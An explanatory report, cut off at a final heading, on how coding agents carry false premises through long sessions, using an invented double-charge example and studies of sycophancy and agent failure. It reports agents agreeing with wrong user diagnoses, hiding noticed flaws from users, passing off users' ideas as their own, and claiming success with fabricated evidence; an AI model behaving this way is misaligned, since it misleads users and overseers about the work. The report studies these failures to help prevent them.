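# How long conversations with coding agents build on a false premise

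## How a wrong belief travels through a coding session

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to carry out a request. In a long conversation, a user might ask for a fix, then a feature that builds on the fix, then a test for the feature, and each answer draws on what came before. This is mostly helpful, because the user doesn't have to explain the project again in every message, but it also lets an early error spread. If the user misdiagnoses a bug in the first message, or the agent misreads a file, and nobody checks, later code and explanations come to depend on the mistake.

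A *false premise* is a wrong belief about the task, the code or the environment that later work depends on. Saying that an agent "believes" a statement means only that its output proceeds as if the statement were true. Researchers study parts of this problem under other names. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with what a user says even when the user is wrong. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *context pollution* for errors in a model's earlier outputs that carry over into later ones because they remain in its context.

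### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the program around it that runs the model's commands and controls what text the model receives. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in this sense. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent. The harness combines the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the working folder and the user's message into one prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another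 call, possibly after hundreds of calls.

A small case from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the flavour. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a login file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again, gets three passes, and reports back. Each action, with the reasoning before it, is a *step*. A *turn* is one message from the user or the agent. (Company usage varies: Bolin's turn stretches from the user's message to the agent's reply, while Anthropic's is a single round of tool use.)

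Some notation helps. Write x for the request and c for everything said and done before it. The model draws its output y from a probability distribution

p(y | x, c)

which reads "the probability of y, given x and c". Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, use essentially this notation to compare what a model produces from the bare request with what it produces once c contains a mistake. They separate two sources of bad context, a wrong suggestion from the user and a wrong earlier answer from the model, and in both cases they assume that the user never corrects it.

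The model's weights stay fixed during a session, so information can carry over from one step to the next only through the text. After each step, the agent appends the model's output and the command's result to the existing context. A test result, a user's hunch and the agent's own earlier guess all go in as text, and nothing in this process separates what somebody checked from what somebody supposed. Codex ranks messages by role, with the user's above the model's own, but the rank depends on who wrote the message, not on whether it is right.

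Codex deliberately appends to the prompt because, as Bolin points out, keeping each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one lets the provider reuse computation from the previous call. When a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message where possible rather than editing the earlier one. A user's correction, such as "No, that isn't the cause", is also added at the end, so the explanation it corrects stays in the prompt, along with everything the agent wrote to support it.

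### A double charge in six turns

The following example is invented. An online shop stores its customers' card details with a payment provider. When the provider has confirmed a card for an order, it sends a notification to the shop's server, where a function called the handler charges the card. Some customers complain that they were charged twice for one order. This happens because the provider sometimes sends the same notification again, and the handler, which keeps no record of what it has processed, charges the card again.

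Real payment providers do resend events. Stripe warns that a server may occasionally receive the same event more than once, and it retries failed deliveries for up to three days. A reply that takes too long counts as a failure. Checkout.com says in *Duplicate webhooks received* that the usual trigger is a ten-second wait for a reply. Both companies recommend checking the event's number before acting on it.

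The turn numbers below count the agent's turns only. A short message from the user comes before each.

At turn 1 the user writes that the shop is charging people twice because of a race condition, and asks for a lock. A race condition is a fault that depends on timing. In this case, two threads (parallel strands of one program) would be handling the same order at the same instant and both charging it. A lock prevents this by letting in only one thread at a time. The user's guess is reasonable, and the agent adds a lock for each order, so that a second thread gives up if it arrives while the first is still charging.

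The user then asks for a test. At turn 2 the agent writes one that starts two threads on the same order and counts the charges. There are two charges without the lock and one with it, so the test passes. This shows that the lock works, but not whether two threads ever collided in the live shop.

A week later the double charges are back. At turn 3 the agent concludes that the lock was too narrow and replaces it with a single lock for all payments, held from the arrival of a notification until the server replies. The test still passes because a second thread for an order already in progress still gives up. But threads for unrelated orders now wait for the lock too, which delays replies, and some miss the provider's deadline. The provider marks those deliveries as failed and sends them again later, when the lock is free. The handler then charges the card a second time, so double charges are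 more common than before the change.

In turn 4, the user asks for a module that refunds customers automatically. Colliding threads would produce two charges almost at once, so the agent writes the module to treat two charges on one order as duplicates only if they fall within two seconds of each other. The module also takes the payment lock before it writes anything. Most of the real duplicates are minutes or hours apart, so the module ignores them.

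By now the checkout is slow enough that the user mentions it. At turn 5 the agent puts a queue in front of the handler, so the server stores each notification and replies at once, and a background worker processes it later under the lock. Stripe recommends such a queue, and it is a good change in its own right. It also brings the replies back under the deadline, so the provider resends less often and double charges become rarer, but the user and the agent both credit the lock for the improvement.

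At turn 6 the user asks the agent to write down what they have learned. The agent adds a line to the project's instruction file saying that all payment writes must hold the payment lock to prevent double charges.

One search of the server's log would have stopped the wrong belief at turn 1. The log shows event 4417 arriving at 14:02 and again at 14:31, with a charge after each. Two colliding threads cannot produce charges 29 minutes apart. If no event number had repeated, the search would have proved less, because Stripe sometimes generates two separate events for the same thing. To catch those, the agent would have to compare the event type and the payment it refers to.

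Before the agent has edited anything, one message is enough to correct the premise. The agent then skips the lock, records event numbers and ignores any it has already processed. At turn 6 that fix is still only a few lines, but it is now the smallest part of the job. Someone has to remove the lock from the handler, the refund module and the queue worker, or find a separate reason to keep it. They also have to remove the two-second rule, correct the note, and replace the test with one that delivers the same event twice, some time apart. The shop owes money to the customers the rule missed. The queue should stay, so whoever cleans up can't just restore last month's version and has to decide, piece by piece, what depended on the race condition and what was sound anyway.

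### Three places where the premise is kept

By turn 6, the mistaken belief in a race condition appears in the conversation, in the code and its tests, and in a written note. Removing it from one of these doesn't remove it from the other two.

The conversation holds the user's diagnosis, the agent's agreement and progress reports that assume both are correct. This is the c of the formula, and it lasts as long as the session does. A *fresh conversation*, meaning a new session that sees the project's files but not the earlier messages, clears it completely, which is enough if the mistake was only ever in the chat. Nam and colleagues open with a familiar scene in which the model keeps offering the same failed fix and the user keeps pasting back the same error, until a new session produces a working solution straight away.

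Suppose instead that a fresh agent opens the shop's payment folder after turn 6. It finds a lock, a passing test for double charges, a worker that takes the lock and a refund rule with a two-second window, all consistent with one another. The user's guess about the race condition was in the old conversation, so from the files alone the race condition looks like something the team established long ago. Errors in code do outlast the conversations that produced them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) started every request in a fresh conversation, and requests that built on broken code still failed about twice as often.

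Written notes are the most durable of the three. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts every session by loading the instruction file CLAUDE.md and the index of an "auto memory" that the agent writes for itself. Memory files stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. A timestamp can show when the agent last wrote to a file, but not whether anyone checked the contents. Claude Code also delivers CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, and Codex gives its standing user instructions the user role too. So a sentence the agent wrote at turn 6 can reappear the next morning as if the user had said it.

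Agents act on these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow instructions well in AGENTS.md, the equivalent file that many other agents read. Agents can even follow an outdated file over the code it describes (*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, 2026).

Like notes, summaries can preserve a wrong belief. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary. This probably entrenches a mistake like the lock. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's automatic compaction is designed to keep key decisions, and "hold the lock, because of the race condition" is about as clear a key decision as the session contains. The harness then reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk and, according to Anthropic, re-reads up to five of the session's most recently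 modified files, which in the shop would include the payment code. The premise can therefore return through the summary, the note and the code within moments of the old messages disappearing. Codex users also can't fully check which assumptions compaction preserved, because part of the compacted record is encrypted.

### What "echo chamber" means here

Warnings about long conversations with agreeable models sometimes use the term "echo chamber", as an MIT researcher does in Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. This report uses the term more narrowly, for coding sessions in which the user and the agent each treat the other's acceptance as confirmation and no new evidence enters. For example, a user suggests that a race condition is causing a bug. The agent adds a lock without objecting, and the user takes that as an expert's agreement. The user then replies "good,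 now add a test", and the agent treats that message as approval of the diagnosis, though neither of them has checked whether the race condition exists.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out why this feels like learning. Take a person who has seen some initial data d₀, settles on a hypothesis h\* and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased source would draw the next example, d₁, from the real process. An agreeable chatbot draws it from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if h\* were true. The person doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses that people might have started from and the examples they might then receive, the result is

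E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

so the expected belief after the exchange equals the belief before it. As a group, people get no closer to the truth. Each individual nevertheless grows surer of their own h\* as the exchanges continue, because the examples keep fitting it. The argument needs no vanity or wishful thinking on the person's part. A perfectly rational reasoner who is wrong about where the examples come from ends up in the same position.

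Batista and Griffiths then recruited 557 people for a guessing game with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and received a new sequence from the chatbot in each later round. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A participant who guessed "goes up by two" and then received 8-10-12 could not tell which rule was right, because the sequence fits both. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random even sequences chosen without regard to their guesses. That comparison was exploratory, and the random group also had the most people missing a final confidence rating, so the fivefold gap should be read with some caution. When the chatbot deliberately contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, compared with 8.4% when it tried to confirm them, a difference that was not statistically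 significant.

The two-thread test at turn 2 has the same flaw as testing 8-10-12, because the agent derived it from the assumed race condition and it would pass whether or not the race condition was real. The fault's return at turn 3 was information from outside the conversation, but the user and agent used it only to decide how big the lock should be, not as evidence about the cause. A shop's coding agent also has a log it can search, which the chatbot in the experiment lacked, so the user and agent keep reinforcing each other's belief only as long as neither thinks to check the log.

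Building on a false premise is different from forgetting instructions, although users may see both late in a long session. An agent that forgets has lost correct information from its context. Anthropic warns that compaction can drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and an agent might then go back to a library that the user had ruled out. An agent working from a false premise still has the false statement in its context and follows it.

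*CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction in long agent tasks, offers some evidence that omissions and distortions in a summary lead to different behaviour. Among failed runs, agents repeated finished work more often, by 18.2 percentage points, when the summary had left out something critical. They committed themselves without verification more often, by 10.5 points, when the summary had distorted a goal or a constraint. Distorted facts were associated with increases of a little over 7 points in each behaviour, so the distinction is not clean. These associations among failed runs do not establish a cause.

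The usual way to keep an agent from forgetting a rule is to put it in CLAUDE.md, as Anthropic advises. This helps when the rule is correct, but putting the false rule about the payment lock there carries the mistake into every later session.

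## Checking what the user has told the agent

The user's first message in the shop example contained a correct fact (customers were paying twice), a wrong diagnosis (a race condition) and a wrong design (a lock). Many requests to coding agents mix facts with diagnoses and designs, because people who report a bug usually have a theory about it and may name the file where they think it is. Programmers call one version of this the XY problem, in which somebody asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the underlying problem, Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the engine is making a terrifying rattle.

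### Planting a wrong suggestion

Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind added one piece of bad advice to each task in a set of existing benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks concern code. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and it checks the agent's work with *hidden tests*, which the agent cannot see. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor whose tasks require changes to several files. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as configuring a server.

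A language model, the generator, writes the advice. It receives the task and the correct solution, explores the files, and writes a suggestion meant to leave some tests failing if the agent follows it. The suggestion may point to the wrong file, the wrong change or the wrong cause. It must start with "I think" and cannot hedge with "maybe" or "probably". The code, the tests and the problem description stay the same, so the task is as solvable as before, and the agent is free to ignore the advice.

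One task comes from the web framework Django, whose username validators accept names that end in a line break. In the planted suggestion, the user says that the validators work as designed and that the login forms should strip the line break instead. A competent colleague might make the same suggestion.

If S is the agent's score on the original tasks and S′ its score with the bad advice, the relative change is

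Δ = (S′ − S) / S

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without the advice and with it, followed by the relative change (Δ) in brackets. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks without the advice and 32 with it, so Δ = (32 − 60) / 60, or −46.7%.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 (−10.9%) | 53.8 → 37.2 (−30.8%) | 67.4 → 36.0 (−46.7%) |
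| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 (−9.2%) | 53.8 → 42.8 (−20.3%) | 68.5 → 44.9 (−34.4%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 (−10.5%) | 61.5 → 63.0 (+2.4%) | 67.4 → 53.9 (−20.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 (−16.1%) | 71.0 → 59.5 (−16.2%) | 67.9 → 61.7 (−9.1%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 (−20.5%) | 57.5 → 48.0 (−16.5%) | 76.5 → 58.0 (−24.2%) |

The one improvement is three extra tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance. The other results are hard to dismiss as chance. A high starting score did not reliably prevent a large drop. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest starting score on SWE-bench Verified but lost a larger share of it than any Gemini model did.

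The Terminal-Bench column is a poor basis for comparing companies. The Gemini models received advice they had generated themselves, while Claude and GPT received advice from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a model may well be more easily misled by its own false leads.

Wu and colleagues also calculate the drop using only the tasks that each model had originally solved, which gives larger figures, up to −50.0% on Terminal-Bench. They present this as isolating the effect of the advice, but it seems to overstate it, because agents vary from run to run and would fail some of these tasks on a second attempt anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 lost a quarter of its solved Terminal-Bench tasks, but its overall score fell by only 9.1%, which means it also solved about a third of the tasks it had failed before. Bad advice is unlikely to help that often, so many of these changes are probably run-to-run variation. The whole-benchmark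 figures in the table are more reliable because they count gains as well as losses.

In SWE-bench Verified, 298 of the 500 problem statements already contained the reporter's own opinion about the cause or the fix. An agent given a second, contradictory opinion might fail out of confusion, so the researchers had a model split each report into a factual description and the user's opinion, and replaced only the opinion. As a control, they reassembled some reports with the original opinion. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.2% of the untouched reports, 76.6% of the reassembled ones and 68.8% of those with the wrong opinion. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 78.0%, 77.2% and 70.8%. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the wrong opinion rather than the rewriting.

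All of these numbers describe advice designed to mislead, produced by a generator that had the answer. Real users' mistakes are less effective at misleading an agent, and XYEval doesn't measure how often users are wrong.

### When agents notice the misdirection

A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results in one run. Wu and colleagues had a language model read the trajectories and mark where the agent disagreed with the bad advice and where it explicitly accepted it. Disagreement was concentrated in the successful runs, and explicit acceptance appeared almost only in failed ones. This pattern follows partly from the setup, since the generator designed the advice to cause failures, so the timing is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, agents that failed usually accepted the suggestion early in the run. Agents that succeeded either spotted the flaw immediately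 or came to disagree as evidence from their tools accumulated. Runs with bad advice were about as long as runs without it, so a user can't tell from a run's length that it has gone wrong.

When agents complied, they mostly did so because they took the user's suggestion as fact. The share of compliant moments where this happened ranged from 53.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 89.3% for GPT 5.5. Agents seldom complied because they thought the user had the right to decide. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced a doubt but complied anyway in 19.0% of the moments when it complied.

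In the Django task, Gemini 3.5 Flash later presented the user's idea as its own, writing, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". On SWE-bench Verified, the bad advice more than doubled the rate at which agents did this with the suggested idea. In a long session this matters beyond the single task, because to anyone who reads the context later, including the model, the user and the agent seem to have reached the same diagnosis independently.

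Even an agent that notices the problem may not mention it, so the lack of an objection doesn't show that the agent found nothing wrong. XYEval includes a customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated user. In their private reasoning, the agents identified the flaw in the user's idea, or the rule against it, in an average of 92.1% of trajectories. In those trajectories, the three Gemini models expressed no disagreement to the user 23% to 34% of the time. Nobody has shown that coding agents stay silent at the same rate.

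Agents sometimes recover from a user's false suggestion by running the code. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow the user's suggestions exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.6%. The researchers attribute this to the agents using tests to correct themselves. Some of the suggestions may also have been harmless, because they instructed the generator to make its best attempt when it couldn't find a suggestion that would break the tests.

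A general warning in the system prompt (the standing instructions that the agent receives before the user's message) had mixed results. It told agents to evaluate every suggestion critically because users sometimes propose steps based on false beliefs. On Terminal-Bench, the warning cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss from 46.7% to 18.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 34.4% to 16.4%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash ended slightly above its original score. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash's loss shrank only from 9.2% to 6.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's didn't shrink at all. A warning that quoted the exact bad suggestion and told the agent to ignore it removed almost the whole loss for both models, but writing such a warning requires already knowing which suggestion is bad.

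### Requests that assume the code needs work

A request can also contain an unstated premise. "Refactor this further" assumes that the code still needs refactoring (restructuring without changing what it does). In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would question this premise. They gave Codex and Claude Code 60 Java codebases, 50 of them short, clean textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated developer, instructed never to say what to change or why, asked for more refactoring ten times in the same session. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code unchanged in 454 turns, about 15%.

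Most of the measurable improvement in quality came in the first turn, but the agents kept rewriting the code. On the algorithms, the amount they changed before first declining to edit ranged from 8 times the size of the original code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31 times (GPT-5.4). On the larger student projects, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 times. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, at turn 3.2 on average, but resumed when the requests continued. It then changed another 6.7 times the size of the original code, more than any other model did after stopping.

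The study's most striking figure is also its least reliable. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said that no change was needed. A keyword search identified those statements, and Jiang and colleagues put its precision at 72%, apparently counting a match as correct only if the agent made no edit that turn. If so, the turns counted as search errors are the same turns in which the agents contradicted themselves. A turn in which an agent tidies a method and then reports that the code is now clean could be counted as either a search error or a contradiction.

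A reasonable objection to the whole design is that an agent that refactors when its user asks for refactoring is doing its job. The researchers deliberately chose this user as a worst case, and they didn't check whether the code still worked afterwards. However, concrete directions in the style of an experienced developer didn't help, and in a smaller test they increased the amount of rewriting before the first stop. Higher reasoning effort didn't remove the problem either. Over a long session, the additions accumulate. GPT-5.4 added about 48 classes and methods per algorithm and deleted about 16, and later work may depend on any of the additions. The fact that an agent makes a requested change is therefore weak evidence that the change was needed.

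### Novices with an agreeable assistant

XYEval and the refactoring study both use simulated or scripted users, whereas *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes per script to repair two training scripts with four planted errors each. They worked on one script with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, and on the other with a chatbot without that instruction, which tended to correct misconceptions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

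The researchers scored each repaired model on fresh data by its F1 score, a measure that combines how many of the cases it flags are right with how many of the right cases it finds. They then expressed the gain as a share of what a full repair would achieve:

improvement = (F1 after − F1 at the start) / (F1 of the full repair − F1 at the start)

The students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely with both chatbots. The students brought misconceptions to the two chatbots at similar rates and relied on both chatbots to a similar degree. But they spent 47.4% of their working time acting on bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot and about 3% with the corrective one.

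Seventeen of the 24 students didn't identify the difference in agreeableness between the two chatbots, and the students rated both about equally helpful and reliable. One student blamed poor results on having asked uninformed questions.

The effect is probably smaller in practice. Bo and colleagues told the students to start from their own hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. An intermediate model with access to the planted errors also listed each student's misconceptions for the chatbots, so the corrective chatbot had more information than an ordinary assistant would. The chatbots also only gave advice, whereas a coding agent can run the script and check the result. Still, the experiment undermines the common defence of trusting users to notice when an assistant is merely agreeing with them. Corrections don't always work either. One student dismissed an accurate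 correction and then rated the chatbot as unreliable for making it.

### Does longer acquaintance make it worse?

An agent may grow more agreeable the longer it works with someone. The best evidence on this comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, each in one continuous conversation that averaged 90 queries.

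The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong. Without any earlier context, the rate of sycophantic responses ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They compared these baselines with responses generated after three kinds of context.

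A short profile of the user, distilled from the conversations as a chatbot's memory feature might do, had the largest effect on most models. It raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The conversations themselves added only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations added 25 points and the profile made no significant difference. Neither changed the rate significantly for GPT 5.1.

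Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. So part of the effect can't come from knowing the person. (Llama 4 Scout's figures need extra care, because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts and the researchers had to discard those.)

In the same study, political explanations drifted towards the user's views only when the model could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

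None of this concerned code. Jain and colleagues compared having context with having none, but they did not compare the first week with the second, so they can't say whether agreement grows with time. The result about profiles is probably the most relevant to coding agents, which also carry notes from session to session, but a note about a payment lock differs from a description of someone's personality.

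XYEval plants one suggestion at the start of a task and scores the code at the end, so it doesn't fill this gap. Its figures show how often agents go wrong at turn 1, but it doesn't measure how a premise gathers support over many turns, as the one in the shop did, or how much harder the error is to correct by turn 6.

### Two explanations for the agreement

The usual explanation is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores.

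Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic than it was before. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to request x, where x includes any earlier conversation, and β for how strongly training pushes towards reward. In the idealised case, the trained model's probabilities are

p_trained(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

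Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common if and only if that factor is larger, on average, for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it.

Suppose a model agrees with a false diagnosis 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correcting answer. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7. The odds rise from 3:7 to roughly 8:7, so the model now agrees 54% of the time. A model that started at 1% would end up below 3%, so this kind of training adds little agreement when the model already gives the right answer almost every time.

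The reward can come from unit tests instead of human preferences. The same paper notes that if the tests reward agreement, they are probably badly specified. This gives some reason to hope that agents will be less sycophantic when coding than in conversation. But a unit test checks only the code, so an agent can pass it without telling the user that the diagnosis was wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a different account. A model is supposed to revise its answers when new information enters its context. They argue that a model defers to a user's false claim when it does this ordinary updating but gives the user's word too much weight.

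One study tested four models on multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than the same claim from a neutral third party, but they followed claims from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool far more often still. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. They agreed with the user about as often when only a private grader would see the answer. If they were agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less in that case.

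That last result doesn't rule out the training explanation, because a habit learned from people's approval could persist when nobody is there to approve. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since training may cause the model to give the user's word extra weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad present their account as a refinement of the older one.

If the same process handles a user's hunch and a reliable correction, as the updating account holds, then weakening it makes the model less responsive to both. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though the suggestion was correct on half of the questions in this comparison. Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops were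 closely correlated (0.87 across the four models).

The researchers also took two small open models and set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that they had selected only for their role in sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer accurate corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. This shows that sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources depend partly on the same weights, at least in small models that answer quiz questions.

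A coding agent depends on this kind of updating more than most systems, because test results and log lines are also text in its context. An agent that rejected the user's claim of a race condition by distrusting everything in its context would also distrust the log. For agents given the XYEval warning, Wu and colleagues report only runs with bad advice, so some of the recovery on Terminal-Bench could come from rejecting advice whether or not it is good. Testing with both good and bad advice, and reporting both scores, would show whether it does.

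### Putting a diagnosis to the agent

In the shop example, the user could have opened with a message like this: "Some customers have paid twice for one order. I suspect a race condition, but I haven't checked. Before you change any code, tell me what the server log would show if I'm wrong, and look for it." The message does three things, some better supported by evidence than others.

The XYEval control suggests that separating the symptom from the diagnosis does little harm, since splitting the reports and reassembling them lowered performance by less than one percentage point. Whether the separation helps is untested, because the researchers never ran the descriptions without an opinion attached. Leaving out the user's opinion altogether also has a drawback, because the user may be right, and an agent given only a symptom will form its own diagnosis, which can also be wrong.

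It states the diagnosis as a guess. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the effect of such phrasing in chat, using controlled experiments that compared questions with statements. Models were more sycophantic towards statements, and increasingly so as the user sounded more certain. Turning the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than an instruction not to be sycophantic. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports a 24% reduction in agreement across 440 variations of the prompts. XYEval doesn't show whether coding agents respond in the same way, because all of its suggestions were confident.

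Finally, it asks for an observation that could refute the diagnosis, which rules out the two-thread test of the lock. None of these studies tested that request on a coding agent, so the support is indirect. Some of the successful agents in XYEval changed course because of what their tools returned, and people in Batista and Griffiths's number game did better with examples chosen without regard to their guess.

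The agent should run the search itself and show the output. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that a user's report of a tool's output influenced most models nearly as much as the output itself, so a misremembered log line may influence a model almost as much as a real one. If the real log shows two charges from different threads milliseconds apart, the race condition explanation has passed a test it could have failed, and the lock is worth writing.

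## Checking what the agent has assumed for itself

In the shop example, the user's theory of a race condition depended on an unstated premise that the payment provider sends each notification only once. The agent could have assumed this without the user's help. If the user had only complained about double charges, the agent would have read the handler and formed some idea of how notifications arrive, probably without labelling it a guess.

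Agents make many such assumptions in every task, and most of the wrong ones are harmless. The hard part is finding the few that the result depends on while they are still easy to drop.

### How early a run goes wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The runs came from seven models, each in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled the labels.

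The annotators marked three points in every failed run. The *decisive error* is the mistake that, in hindsight, determined the outcome, and it need not be the first mistake. *Lock-in* is the point after which they saw no recovery. The third is the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, lock-in around step 12 and the first visible sign around step 16.

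The median window between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step. (It is shorter than the distance between the two medians because the windows were very uneven. In 239 runs the agent could still recover for more than ten steps, while in about 39% of failures there was no window at all.)

A false premise that the agent hadn't checked was the most common trigger of decisive errors (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge of a tool or subject (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). Zhao and colleagues group false premises and neglected requirements with other errors in which the agent misused available information. This group accounted for 57.9% of decisive errors overall, and between 44% and 80% in each combination of model and harness.

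In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the Git program tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to search for the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes folders. The command printed nothing, but a successful `cd` prints nothing either, so the agent carried on as if it were inside the repository. It was still in the folder where it had started. As written, the command stays in the current folder and gives no error if the search finds nothing, which is probably what happened.

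At step 6 the agent asked Git for the name of the current branch and created a new one. It again saw no output, but this time the missing output was a clue, because Git normally prints a branch name when asked for one. The annotators placed lock-in at this step. Over the next 16 steps the agent wrote every page of the site into the wrong folder without getting an error. At step 23 it tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git reported that there was no repository. Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

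It seems the agent could still have moved the finished pages at step 23. Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that lock-in describes what happened in one run, not what was possible.

In a second case, the agent saw the relevant message but misread it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It called `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and learned that `sudo` wasn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder under its home directory instead. That directory belonged to the administrator account, so the agent had full rights all along. One of its own commands had shown this. The command was written to create `/srv/shared` and to run `sudo` only if that worked, so the error about `sudo` meant that the agent had created the folder.

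### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted all the failures by what the agent mostly did in its remaining steps, which they count as wasted.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
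| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps. It is easy to mistake for progress because the agent admits that something is wrong and each repair is plausible by itself. The shop's agent did this at turn 3, when the double charges returned and it responded with a bigger lock. Fabricated evidence appeared in 26% of failed runs, including those where it wasn't the main behaviour, and 84% of it began at or after lock-in.

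The models in this study date from 2025, and no combination of model and harness solved more than 45% of the tasks. The newer models in XYEval solved at least two thirds of their Terminal-Bench tasks when they received no bad advice. The two sets of tasks may differ, but the share of failures that begin with a false premise could well have changed since 2025.

### Counting the wrong claims

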